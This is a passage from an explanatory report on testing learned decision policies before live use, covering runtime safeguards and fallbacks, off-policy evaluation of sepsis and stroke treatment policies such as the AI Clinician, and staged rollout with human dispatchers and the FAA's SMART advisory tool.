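After the safeguard accepts a proposal, the system can return to the rest of the reference schedule and still meet every hard deadline. If the safeguard rejects a proposal, the system discards the soft work in it and follows the reference schedule. Applying this argument to each proposal in turn proves that no hard job is ever late.

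The test is deliberately stricter than necessary, because checking exactly whether the remaining jobs still fit would take too long. Adding up the work isn't enough to show that they fit. For example, three 6-millisecond jobs need 18 milliseconds in total, and two chips with 10 milliseconds each have 20, but one chip would have to run two of the jobs, which takes 12 milliseconds.

The researchers ran the policy with and without the safeguard, with a soft job arriving every 10 milliseconds on average.

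| | Hard deadlines met | Soft deadlines met |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| With the safeguard | 100% | 81.41% |

At a success rate of 99.8%, a system with 20 hard jobs a second would miss a hard deadline every 25 seconds on average. The safeguard removed these misses with almost no harm to the soft jobs. Blanco and colleagues describe the fallback rate as very low and attribute this to training, in which the policy could see which jobs were hard and received a large penalty for each one it missed. When they put the same safeguard around other schedulers, the best of them met 59.5% of soft deadlines.

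The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so unlike a proof about one particular network, it still holds after retraining. But it assumes a maximum running time for each step. In the experiments these maximums came from profiling (measurement), and the proof doesn't cover a step that runs longer than its assumed maximum.

The ambulance service can't copy the reference schedule, because emergency calls don't arrive at known times. Its fallback would be the nearest-ambulance rule or a human dispatcher. Neither comes with a proof, so the team would have to measure how well the fallback works.

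### Testing with and without the safeguard

The team should run the policy alone and with its safeguard on the same simulated shifts. Suppose that in 100,000 shifts, the policy alone fails 40 times and the safeguarded system fails 3 times. The upper 95% confidence bound for the safeguarded system is about 0.8 failures per 10,000 shifts, which is within the limit. But comparing the results shift by shift might show that only one shift failed in both runs. In that case, the safeguard prevented 39 failures and caused two, perhaps by rejecting good choices and delaying the response.

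Testing the policy without the safeguard also shows how much the service depends on the safeguard. A policy trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked. If the policy alone fails four times as often as the limit allows, a fault that silently disables the safeguard is a serious hazard.

The policy and the safeguard can also fail together. If an ambulance's position report is three minutes old, the policy may choose the wrong vehicle and the safeguard may approve it, because both use the same report. A test that corrupts the shared data will reveal this failure, unlike one that corrupts only the policy's output.

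The team should also test the safeguard with actions it ought to reject, such as sending a vehicle that is out of service, and count how many it lets through. Otherwise, a fallback rate of zero could mean either that the policy never chooses such actions or that the safeguard isn't connected.

### Recording the fallback rate

The fallback rate is the share of decisions for which the fallback takes over. Fallbacks can be concentrated in a few shifts, which an average doesn't show. If the safeguard rejects one decision in 200, that is an average of 0.6 rejections per shift. But if all the rejections fall in the 2% of shifts that are stretched, each of those shifts has about 30, when the human dispatchers are busiest.

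The team should also record the reason for each fallback, since an unsafe choice, a late answer and missing data have different remedies. If the system uses the fallback very often, the results mostly describe the fallback, and the policy may be safe only because the system rarely uses it.

### Forcing the fallback to run

A good policy may never trigger its fallback in normal testing. For example, the job-shop system by Kotary and colleagues, described in the review by Liu and colleagues, had a backup method for contradictory job orders that never ran during testing. The tests suggest that such contradictions are rare, but they don't show whether the backup works.

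Other evidence in the review is also incomplete. In one system, a conventional solver took over whenever a learned proposal for part of a problem failed a check. The tests exercised this fallback only as a step inside the algorithm, not as a way to recover a complete schedule. In another system, used by a manufacturer, planners could change a schedule or request a new one. The published account doesn't cover how often they did so, how many cases they could handle or whether they finished in time.

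Liu and colleagues count a recovery process as complete only if it has a defined trigger, it can produce an alternative, it runs a new check on that alternative, and there is evidence that all of this fits within the deadline.

The ambulance team can trigger the fallback deliberately by making the policy crash, answer late or choose an impossible action. About 300 forced runs without a failure would show, by the zero-failure formula and with 95% confidence, that the fallback fails less than once in 100 uses. If the fallback takes over in one shift out of 100 and fails once in 100 uses, those failures alone would reach the service's limit of one failed shift in 10,000.

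The forced runs should start from states in which the fallback is likely to be needed. Three hundred successes on quiet nights are little evidence that the fallback will work in a storm. The team should save the states in which the safeguard rejected the policy during ordinary tests and start many of the forced runs from those states.

Each run should also continue to the end of the shift. The fallback may leave the ambulances in positions that were rare in the policy's training, so the policy could make a mistake soon after it resumes control.

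### Checking the fallback under peak load

A fallback that works for one call may be too slow for several. Suppose the control room gives the policy 20 seconds to answer before passing the call to a human dispatcher, who takes 45 seconds to choose an ambulance. A single call then waits 65 seconds, which is within the two-minute limit. If the policy stops responding just as three calls arrive and only one dispatcher is free, the third call waits 20 + 3 × 45 = 155 seconds, which breaks the limit, so the shift fails.

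When the team times the whole release path, it therefore has to include the fallback and any new check of the fallback's choice, at the highest demand the operating conditions allow and with the planned number of staff. Blanco and colleagues' design includes an upper limit on the scheduler's total computing time in the timing model. To stay within that limit, they cap the number of job steps the policy considers at once and leave out soft jobs first. They estimate that the policy needs about 38 microseconds of each 5-millisecond period. They give only a bound on how the safeguard's computing time grows with the number of hard steps, so anyone building such a system would still have to measure that time.

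If the ambulance fallback is too slow, the team can shorten the policy's timeout, add staff or use the nearest-ambulance rule before involving a person. With a 5-second timeout and a rule that answers immediately, the system would assign ambulances to all three calls within seconds. The rule might make worse choices than a dispatcher, so the team would have to repeat the failure tests with the new fallback.

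## Estimating performance from records of past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records of decisions made by another person or system. These records come from the real service, so they include the late reports and long hospital handovers that a simulator may leave out. Proofs and simulated tests depend instead on a model of the world outside the policy.

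Hospitals have the strongest reason to estimate a policy's performance from past records, because they can't try a dosing policy on patients just to measure its death rate, and simulators of very sick patients are crude. But the records contain no results for doses that the doctors didn't give, and every method in this section is a way of estimating those missing results.

These methods usually estimate an average, such as the share of patients who survive. A year's records are far too few to assess rare failures, so these methods can't replace the earlier tests for them.

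### Weighting the records that match

The simplest approach gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Let π_b be the behaviour policy, meaning the habits and rules that produced the records, and let π_e be the policy under evaluation. Under either policy, the probability of a complete record is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

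where s₀, s₁ and so on are the patient's states and a₀, a₁ and so on are the treatments. The patient's response to a dose doesn't depend on who chose it, so the two policies share every factor except the action probabilities. Dividing the probability under π_e by the probability under π_b therefore leaves

w = [π_e(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

This is the same kind of weight as in importance sampling for rare failures, but testers usually have to estimate π_b from the records, because they didn't choose it themselves as they chose the altered probabilities there.

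If record i has weight wᵢ and return Rᵢ, the two standard estimates from n records are

ordinary importance sampling = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ

weighted importance sampling = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of ten decisions each, and at every step its doctors chose each of two treatments half the time. A policy that always recommends the same treatment in a given state matches a whole record with probability 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about 10 records match throughout. Each of these has a weight of 1,024, and all the others have a weight of zero.

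If 8 of the 10 matching patients survived, ordinary importance sampling gives a survival rate of 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%, and the weighted version gives 80%. The number of matches also varies by chance, and with 14 matches and 12 survivors, the ordinary estimate would be an impossible 123%, while the weighted one would be 86%. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is still based on only a few patients. For 8 survivors out of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

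The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one record had a weight of 90 and the other nine had weights of 10, the effective sample size would be 3.6.

Longer episodes make matches much rarer. If the invented ambulance service's dispatchers agreed with the learned policy on 90% of decisions, they would agree on all 120 decisions in about one shift out of 310,000. The service would need more than 400 years of records to expect one match.

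### What the weights assume

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) discusses two conditions for an unbiased estimate. The first, overlap, is that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy would take in the same situation. The second is that the records must contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. An influence missing from the records is a hidden confounder. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look grey and the records don't mention this, the drug will seem more dangerous than it is. No statistical test can show that the records have no hidden confounders.

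The estimate of π_b also has to be accurate, and small errors in it multiply over the steps. Matsson and Johansson measured the resulting error in a sepsis simulator, where they could find a policy's true value by running it. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1. When they used a neural network to estimate π_b and episodes of 15 steps, which is about the usual length for sepsis records, the weighted estimate missed the true value by 0.40 on average. That equals an error of 20 percentage points in the survival rate.

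Weighted importance sampling has a further bias when there are few records. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the doctors' care. The bias shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need any record to match the policy throughout. It estimates Q(s, a), the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The program starts with Q equal to zero everywhere. For each recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it calculates

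target = r + γ Q(s′, π_e(s′)),

where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. It then fits a new Q to predict these targets from s and a, and repeats the process until Q settles. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over the patients' starting states, with the action the policy would take in each.

For example, suppose the policy gives a drug to patients with low blood pressure. In the records, 60% of the patients who received it in that state improved and 40% got worse. Among all patients who reached the improved state and then received the policy's next choice, 95% survived, compared with 50% for the worse state. The estimated survival rate under the policy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. The method combines parts of different patients' stays, so in the ten-step example it could use about 5,000 records at each step.

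This method works only if the state contains everything from the patient's history that matters for what happens next. The fitted function must also be flexible enough to represent the true values. Where the policy recommends something doctors rarely did, the function extrapolates, and the resulting estimate can be precise but wrong.

The Q-values that a learning algorithm produces while choosing a policy are usually too high. Suppose 25 doses all lead to 80% survival, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 9 percentage points, as in the parts of ICU-Sepsis with few records. The highest of the 25 estimates will then be about 98% on average. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids much of this overestimation by fitting a separate function to a policy that is already fixed, preferably on records not used in training.

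Doubly robust methods start with a fitted Q and use the weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

Q(s, π_e(s)) + w × (R − Q(s, a)).

Suppose doctors gave a drug to a random 50 of 100 patients, and the model predicts 90% survival for everyone who gets it. That would be 45 of the 50, but only 40 survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0, so the correction is 2 × (40 − 45) / 100, or −10 percentage points. This lowers the estimate from 90% to 80%. The correction averages zero if the model is right, and it removes the model's error if the weights are right. For longer episodes, the method makes a correction at every step.

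| Method | Main requirement, besides overlap and no hidden confounders | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Correct probabilities for past choices | Right on average, but single estimates can be absurd |
| Weighted importance sampling | Correct probabilities for past choices | Less erratic, but biased when few records carry weight |
| Direct Q-values | An accurate model of every action's value | Usually too optimistic |
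| Fitted Q-evaluation | A complete state and a suitable function | Little random variation, but possibly a large hidden bias |
| Doubly robust | Either correct weights or a correct model | Erratic when weights are large, and biased when both parts are wrong |

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extends the doubly robust idea to synthetic records. A generative model produces extra episodes under the new policy, and the real records correct the model's bias. In the paper's tests, the confidence intervals covered the true policy values, unlike those from earlier methods that used synthetic data. The correction still depends on real records in which somebody took the actions the new policy would choose.

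### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London and four colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. They trained 500 candidate policies on records from a Boston hospital, used weighted importance sampling to choose one, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its developers later took the AI Clinician into live studies.

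They estimated the doctors' value at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5, on a scale from −100 if every patient dies to 100 if every patient survives. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, or less after allowing for the discount on later rewards, whereas 16% of these patients died in hospital. It would be extraordinary to halve deaths by changing the doses of two treatments.

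Three of the five developers had already helped to write a warning about this kind of evidence, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, May 2018). The paper's team trained a similar policy on sepsis records from the same Boston database and examined the weights. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the estimates described unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

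Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Under one version of weighted importance sampling, it seemed to outperform every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients whose records match this policy are those who needed neither treatment, and they were the least sick.

The same paper gives reason to doubt evaluations that plot mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the actual doses matched those of their learned policy, but they got similar curves for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to agree with the doctors on the patients who survive.

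In February 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues raised several of these problems with the AI Clinician. They pointed out that a zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They also argued that importance sampling might favour healthier patients in the AI Clinician's evaluation too, and that four-hour steps were too long for a condition in which blood pressure can change within minutes.

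In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the zero-drug score isn't comparable with the others because it uses only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so they argued that the same bias could not explain its score. They accepted that four hours is "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise with the available data. They wrote that the system was far from ready to recommend doses to patients. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

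The reply correctly explains the zero-drug result but doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score is reliable. A policy can give more vasopressor on average while most of its score still comes from an unrepresentative group of patients. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. That shows some overlap at single steps, but even with a 50% chance of a match at each step, only about one record in 8,000 would match at all 13 steps.

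Matsson and Johansson later recreated the AI Clinician from its published code and evaluated it on the Boston records. The AI Clinician seemed better than the doctors, and the zero-drug policy seemed better still. To find out why, they described the doctors' behaviour through ten typical patients. For one relatively healthy type, the AI Clinician recommended fluids that doctors rarely gave, so the few patients who got them had large weights in the estimate. For two other types, it recommended a combination that doctors never gave, so the estimate contained no information about its effect.

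This evidence shows that the scoring method couldn't distinguish a plausible treatment policy from an obviously dangerous one. It doesn't prove that the AI Clinician's doses are worse than the doctors'.

Later work has found similar problems with other scoring choices. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which the algorithms' performance depended heavily on the metric and the set-up, and random policies sometimes won. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) examines the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which gives rare doses the average effect of common ones. Under that rule, random dosing scores 0.780 and the doctors score 0.782. If the simulator instead ends the episode when a rare dose is chosen, the scores are 0.008 and 0.416. The paper therefore gives each policy a range of possible values and ranks one policy above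 another only if their ranges don't overlap.

### Time steps and misaligned records

Nearly all sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's four-hour time steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Sun and Tang concluded that policies trained with 1-hour and 2-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall when training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour.

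The policies' advantage over the doctors was small. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the doctors scored 94.09. When Sun and Tang tested the policies at the step size used in training, the estimates ranged from 94.06 to 95.82, and all four confidence intervals included the doctors' score.

Their results show how a low effective sample size produces high scores. Among the candidate policies, estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and lower when it was larger. One of the policies selected for the final test scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.2, out of roughly 2,750 test stays. A team that ranked policies by score alone would have preferred it to nearly all the others.

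Longer time steps raise the effective sample size, because an 80-hour stay contains 80 hourly decisions but only ten 8-hour ones. This makes the estimate less variable but can hide what happened within each step. Suppose a patient receives a vasopressor early in a four-hour window and the blood pressure rises, so the average pressure for the window partly reflects the drug. If the program pairs this average with that dose, the doctor seems to have treated a patient whose pressure was acceptable.

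Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing each window's measurements with the treatment given in the next window. *Off by a Beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Yao and colleagues, is about such misalignment in sepsis data. The AI Clinician's records had a related fault, because they dated laboratory results to when the blood was drawn, before the doctors could have seen them.

Converting records made at irregular times into regular time steps can make the learned policy worse. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, found that standard off-policy measures can fail to detect this drop in performance. These measures use the same resampled records as the training, so they can be affected by the same errors.

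Records can have correct timing and still omit the reason for a decision. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines patients whose doctors stop vasopressors because care has shifted from cure to comfort. The records don't label this shift, so it looks like a decision to reduce treatment for a very sick patient. A policy that copies the pattern could withdraw the drug from someone who might recover. The paper proposes auditing policies with counterfactual cases, because a standard measure of prediction error did not detect the problem. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients by looking for deaths soon after vasopressors were stopped.

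### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

A misleading reward can also create an apparent improvement. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. Each record had two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six possible treatments. The reward was based mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

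Importance sampling was useless here even with only two steps. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, equivalent to about 94 patients in the whole group. Doctors had used some treatments very rarely, including one given to only 2.5% of patients. If a policy recommends that treatment, importance sampling gives each patient who received it a weight of about 40. Two such choices in a row give a weight of about 1,600.

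Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. In about 450 training runs, the learned policies' estimated advantage was 5 to 131 times as large with direct Q-values as with fitted Q-evaluation. The true advantage is unknown, so this ratio measures how much the methods disagree, not the exact size of the error.

With a typical reward, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early worsening of the patient's condition, the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Although statistically significant, this gain equals only about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, where one point is 0.167 in these units. Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

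Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how sick patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee used a second model to predict each patient's Rankin score from information available before treatment, and based the new reward only on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The table shows the effect on two invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted score | Actual score | Original reward | Reward without prognosis |
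|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe stroke | 4 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| Mild stroke | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The original reward (leaving out small extra terms) favours the second patient, who did worse than expected. The new one favours the first.

After Rhee removed prognosis from both the final outcome and the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The gain measured on outcomes after one year also fell, from 0.0133 to -0.0004. A separate analysis found that none of the treatments compared significantly reduced further strokes.

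If fitted Q-evaluation had worked perfectly, removing a pre-treatment prediction from the reward would not have changed the gap between the two policies, because both values would have shifted by the same amount. The gap fell, which suggests that the fitted function had not fully separated severity from treatment. Changing the reward also trains a different policy, which may explain part of the fall.

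### Why the usual confounding check missed it

Researchers often check for hidden confounders with an E-value, the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. An E-value of 1 means that no hidden factor is needed to explain it away. Rhee calculated an E-value for the gain of 0.0101 and got 18.37, a value that would normally look very reassuring.

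The E-value check missed the problem because it concerns factors missing from the records. Severity was in the records, and it affected the result through the reward. An E-value is calculated from the chosen outcome measure, so it can't show that the measure mixes the patient's starting condition with the effect of treatment.

The E-value of 18.37 is also less trustworthy than an ordinary one. Rhee converted the gain into a risk ratio by dividing it by a standard error and taking the exponential, so even a tiny gain can have a huge E-value if the estimate is precise. A conventional calculation for an effect of 0.06 of a Rankin point would probably have given a much lower E-value, so this case exaggerates how easily such a result would pass the usual check.

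Removing prognosis can't prove that the treatment has no effect, because the prediction may absorb part of a real benefit. Rhee estimates that loss at up to 27%. When Rhee removed prognosis only from the final outcome, the gain was 0.0033, and correcting for a 27% loss would raise it to about 0.0045. Removing prognosis also can't prove that any remaining gain comes from treatment, since hidden confounders would still be there. Rhee therefore describes it as a stress test. The result is good evidence against a large average benefit in these hospitals, where most doctors already followed the guidelines, but it doesn't settle whether such a policy could help elsewhere.

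### Vasopressin in 232 hospitals

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger case. It used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals who had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, the policy decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. A choice between two common actions gives much better overlap at each step than a choice among 25 doses.

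The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine.

Two methods favoured the policy. Weighted importance sampling gave it an estimated reward 31 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). A separate regression compared hours when the doctors' action matched the policy with hours when it didn't, adjusting for the patients' changing condition. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate is high, did worse than the doctors.

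Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran falsification tests, which check for effects that shouldn't exist. Agreement with the policy shouldn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, and they found no significant association. But the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a spurious effect as strong as the main result.

The study's E-value was 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of about 1.5 each could explain the result, and the records lacked some plausible candidates, including the source of the infection and how soon doctors treated it. Rhee's stroke study had a much higher E-value, 18.37, but its result was still weaker, so E-values shouldn't be used to rank studies.

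The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. The article doesn't report an effective sample size for the weighted estimate. Even when the doctors and the policy both chose vasopressin for a patient, they chose the same starting hour only 14% of the time.

A randomised trial would be needed to show whether following the policy saves lives. The policy would give vasopressin to about 5,700 more of the 10,217 test patients than doctors did. Doctors may have had good reasons for withholding it that the records don't show. Random assignment would balance those reasons between the groups and also reveal harms that the reward leaves out. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires such trials.

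### The order of the checks

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist based on the stroke study, but no one has yet validated the checklist on other data. The suggested order below, for a hospital or the ambulance team, combines the checklist with the lessons from sepsis. The early checks take little effort, and failing one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Check the timing. Every measurement in a state must have been available to the person who made the decision. People who do the work should also list the reasons for decisions that the records leave out.
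2. Check the overlap. For each type of situation, count how often someone took the action that the policy recommends. Where the answer is never, the records can't support an estimate, and the team should restrict the policy or report a range.
3. Calculate the effective sample size and describe the records that carry the weight. Rhee's threshold is 10% of all records, though this is a rule of thumb. If the weighted patients are younger or have shorter stays than the rest, the estimate is about them. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) notes that such comparisons are standard in causal research but rare in offline reinforcement learning.
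4. Score policies whose quality is already known. Current practice should get a score that agrees with its recorded outcomes. Giving no treatment, choosing at random or always sending the farthest ambulance should score badly.
5. Compare estimators. Fitted Q-evaluation and a weighted or doubly robust estimate should agree on which policy is better, using records that played no part in training. Direct Q-values don't count as confirmation.
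6. Remove prognosis from the reward, run falsification tests and calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be.
7. Repeat the analysis with other time steps, reward weights and random seeds, and report every result.

The process should stop if a policy known to be dangerous scores as well as the learned one in step 4, because the evaluation then can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A narrow confidence interval or similarly biased records from a second hospital won't fix this problem. The team shouldn't use the learned policy's score to justify trying that policy on patients. It can collect better records, or follow Gottesman and colleagues' advice and evaluate a policy closer to current practice, since more of the existing records would count toward the estimate.

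## Moving from tests to live use in stages

When a policy has passed all its earlier tests, nobody has yet acted on any of its decisions. A staged release puts its decisions into effect gradually, so the team can find mistakes in the test evidence while little depends on the policy.

In shadow running, the policy receives live data but nobody acts on its choices. It then advises a person who decides, takes control of a few kinds of decision, and finally takes control of more. The invented ambulance service might plan its stages like this:

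| Stage | What it can reveal | Entry condition | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Late or missing data, slow answers, situations absent from the simulator | The policy, safeguard and fallback have passed their simulated tests | The software slows the live dispatch system, or live data differ from the simulator's and nobody can explain why |
| Advice to dispatchers | Whether dispatchers accept good advice and reject bad advice, and how long that takes | Three months of shadow running with no unexplained breach of a failure rule | A dispatcher accepts a choice that breaks a failure rule, or the average time to assign an ambulance rises by ten seconds |
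| Limited control, for non-urgent calls on weekday shifts | The results of the policy's own actions | Clinicians have reviewed every choice that dispatchers rejected | Any failed shift, or two shifts in a week in which a district goes uncovered for over 20 of the permitted 30 minutes |
| Wider control, adding one kind of call or time of day at a time | Rare conditions and slow changes | Separate evidence for each addition | As for limited control, or any shift in which the policy keeps control outside its operating conditions |

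The team should set these numbers before the first stage, for the same reason that it defines failure before testing. It should also name a person on every shift who can stop the policy without asking permission.

Live stages are mainly useful for checking the assumptions behind the simulated tests, such as how late position reports arrive and how often crews refuse an assignment. They can't establish that the failure rate is very low. Three months contain about 180 shifts, and 180 shifts without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 1.7%, which is over 160 times the service's limit.

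### What shadow running leaves out

Suppose the policy running in shadow mode would send ambulance 4 to a call, but the dispatcher sends ambulance 7. Nobody learns how long ambulance 4 would have taken. When the next call arrives, ambulance 4 is still free and ambulance 7 is busy, so the policy chooses from a situation the dispatcher created. A shadow shift therefore tests 120 separate decisions, each starting from the dispatcher's state, and doesn't show how the policy would handle the consequences of its own earlier choices.

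If the policy agrees with the dispatchers on 90% of decisions, the shift contains about 12 disagreements. The policy could improve or harm the service only through those 12 decisions, but its choices there have no recorded results because they were never carried out. More months of shadow running would only add more disagreements with the same gap in the record.

Shadow running can test some of the service's failure rules better than others. The team can check the 15-minute rule for life-threatening calls at each decision, because it depends only on the journey times expected at that moment. They can partly check the two-minute rule by timing the policy's answers. They can't check the limit on uncovered districts, because the time a district goes uncovered depends on where the policy's earlier decisions would have left the ambulances.

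The team can still learn from each disagreement by simulating the rest of the shift under each choice and seeing which goes better, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Clinicians can also judge the two choices without knowing which came from the policy.

### The AI Clinician's studies in London

The AI Clinician scored highly on past records, but that score was unreliable evidence. It has two registered live studies in London. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a shadow study in two groups of public hospitals. The software reads patients' electronic records and calculates doses, which the doctors on duty don't see. The investigators can then compare the recommended doses with the actual ones. In a later part of the study, they show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether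 they accept the tool and whether it works technically. The planned enrolment is 15 patients.

The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, moves to giving doctors advice. Bedside computers in four intensive-care units show recommendations in real time, and only senior doctors use them. The planned 64 participants include both the doctors and the patients. The study excludes patients whom doctors don't expect to survive 24 hours and those who would not receive full treatment. These exclusions avoid confusing a move to comfort care with a treatment choice, but they also mean the results won't cover some of the sickest patients.

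The registry lists the shadow study as enrolling and XP2 as not yet enrolling, with no results for either. The shadow study's status may be out of date, because XP2's entry uses the past tense to describe earlier shadow work in which off-duty doctors looked at batches of anonymised cases.

Neither study could show that the AI Clinician saves lives. Its developers now estimate that it could cut sepsis deaths by a relative 10%, far less than its score on past records implied. About 19% of UK sepsis patients die, according to the registry's figures, and a randomised trial would need roughly 12,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, from 19.2% to 17.3%. Imperial College London therefore describes XP2 as a feasibility test before a large randomised trial.

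### How advice changes the person who receives it

In the advice stage, the protection a human decision-maker provides depends on how often that person notices a bad recommendation. Suppose the ambulance policy makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 decisions. If dispatchers catch 90% of these, one gets through about every 83 shifts. If months of good advice make them less watchful and they catch only half, one gets through about every 17 shifts, even though the policy hasn't changed. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

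Dispatchers can also trust the policy too little. One who has seen an absurd recommendation may reject the next ten good ones. Comparing two options also takes time, even when the dispatcher ends up with the better one. Dispatchers who mostly confirm the policy's choices get less practice at making their own, and they need that practice because they take over from the policy when conditions are worst.

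Dispatchers might accept 95% of the policy's recommendations because the advice is good or because they have stopped reading it, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two. On a random sample of non-urgent calls, the team can ask dispatchers for their own choice before showing them the policy's. It can then count how often the advice turned a poor choice into a good one, and how often it turned a good choice into a poor one. In simulated drills, the team can also insert bad recommendations and count how many the dispatchers catch.

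To measure the policy's effect on the whole service, the team could randomly choose which shifts receive its advice. Dispatchers may pick up habits from the policy and carry them into shifts without it, which would weaken the comparison.

Good results from a policy that only advises dispatchers don't show that it can act alone, because dispatchers can reject its choices. If they reject 5%, or six per shift, the policy would carry out those six under full control. The plan therefore requires clinicians to review every rejected choice before the next stage.

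### Air traffic advice from SMART

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a tool called SMART over Washington on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that it combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather. By mid-November the FAA was extending it to all 22 of its en-route control centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

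Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica and the FAA, describes SMART, a system at the advice stage. SMART recommends schedules, routes and arrival order. FAA specialists in Washington check the recommendations before passing them on, and local controllers can accept or refuse them. The FAA says SMART cannot take control of an aircraft or replace controllers.

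The article doesn't specify whether a learned policy makes the recommendations. The learned part might only predict traffic, while a solver or fixed rules choose the route, which would call for different tests. The article also doesn't describe any tests from before the launch.

By its account, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and on average each flight was 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is three or four flights a day. These averages cover recommendations that people approved, so they are weak evidence about those they refused. A reader would also need to know how many recommendations SMART made, whether the 10 minutes were measured or forecast, and whether a shorter route for one flight delayed others.

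The FAA went from one region to a national rollout in under eight weeks. All the live experience came from a single autumn, without a full winter or a summer thunderstorm season. The two layers of human approval make this less risky than it would be for a system that acts on its own, provided that people keep checking carefully as the volume of advice grows.

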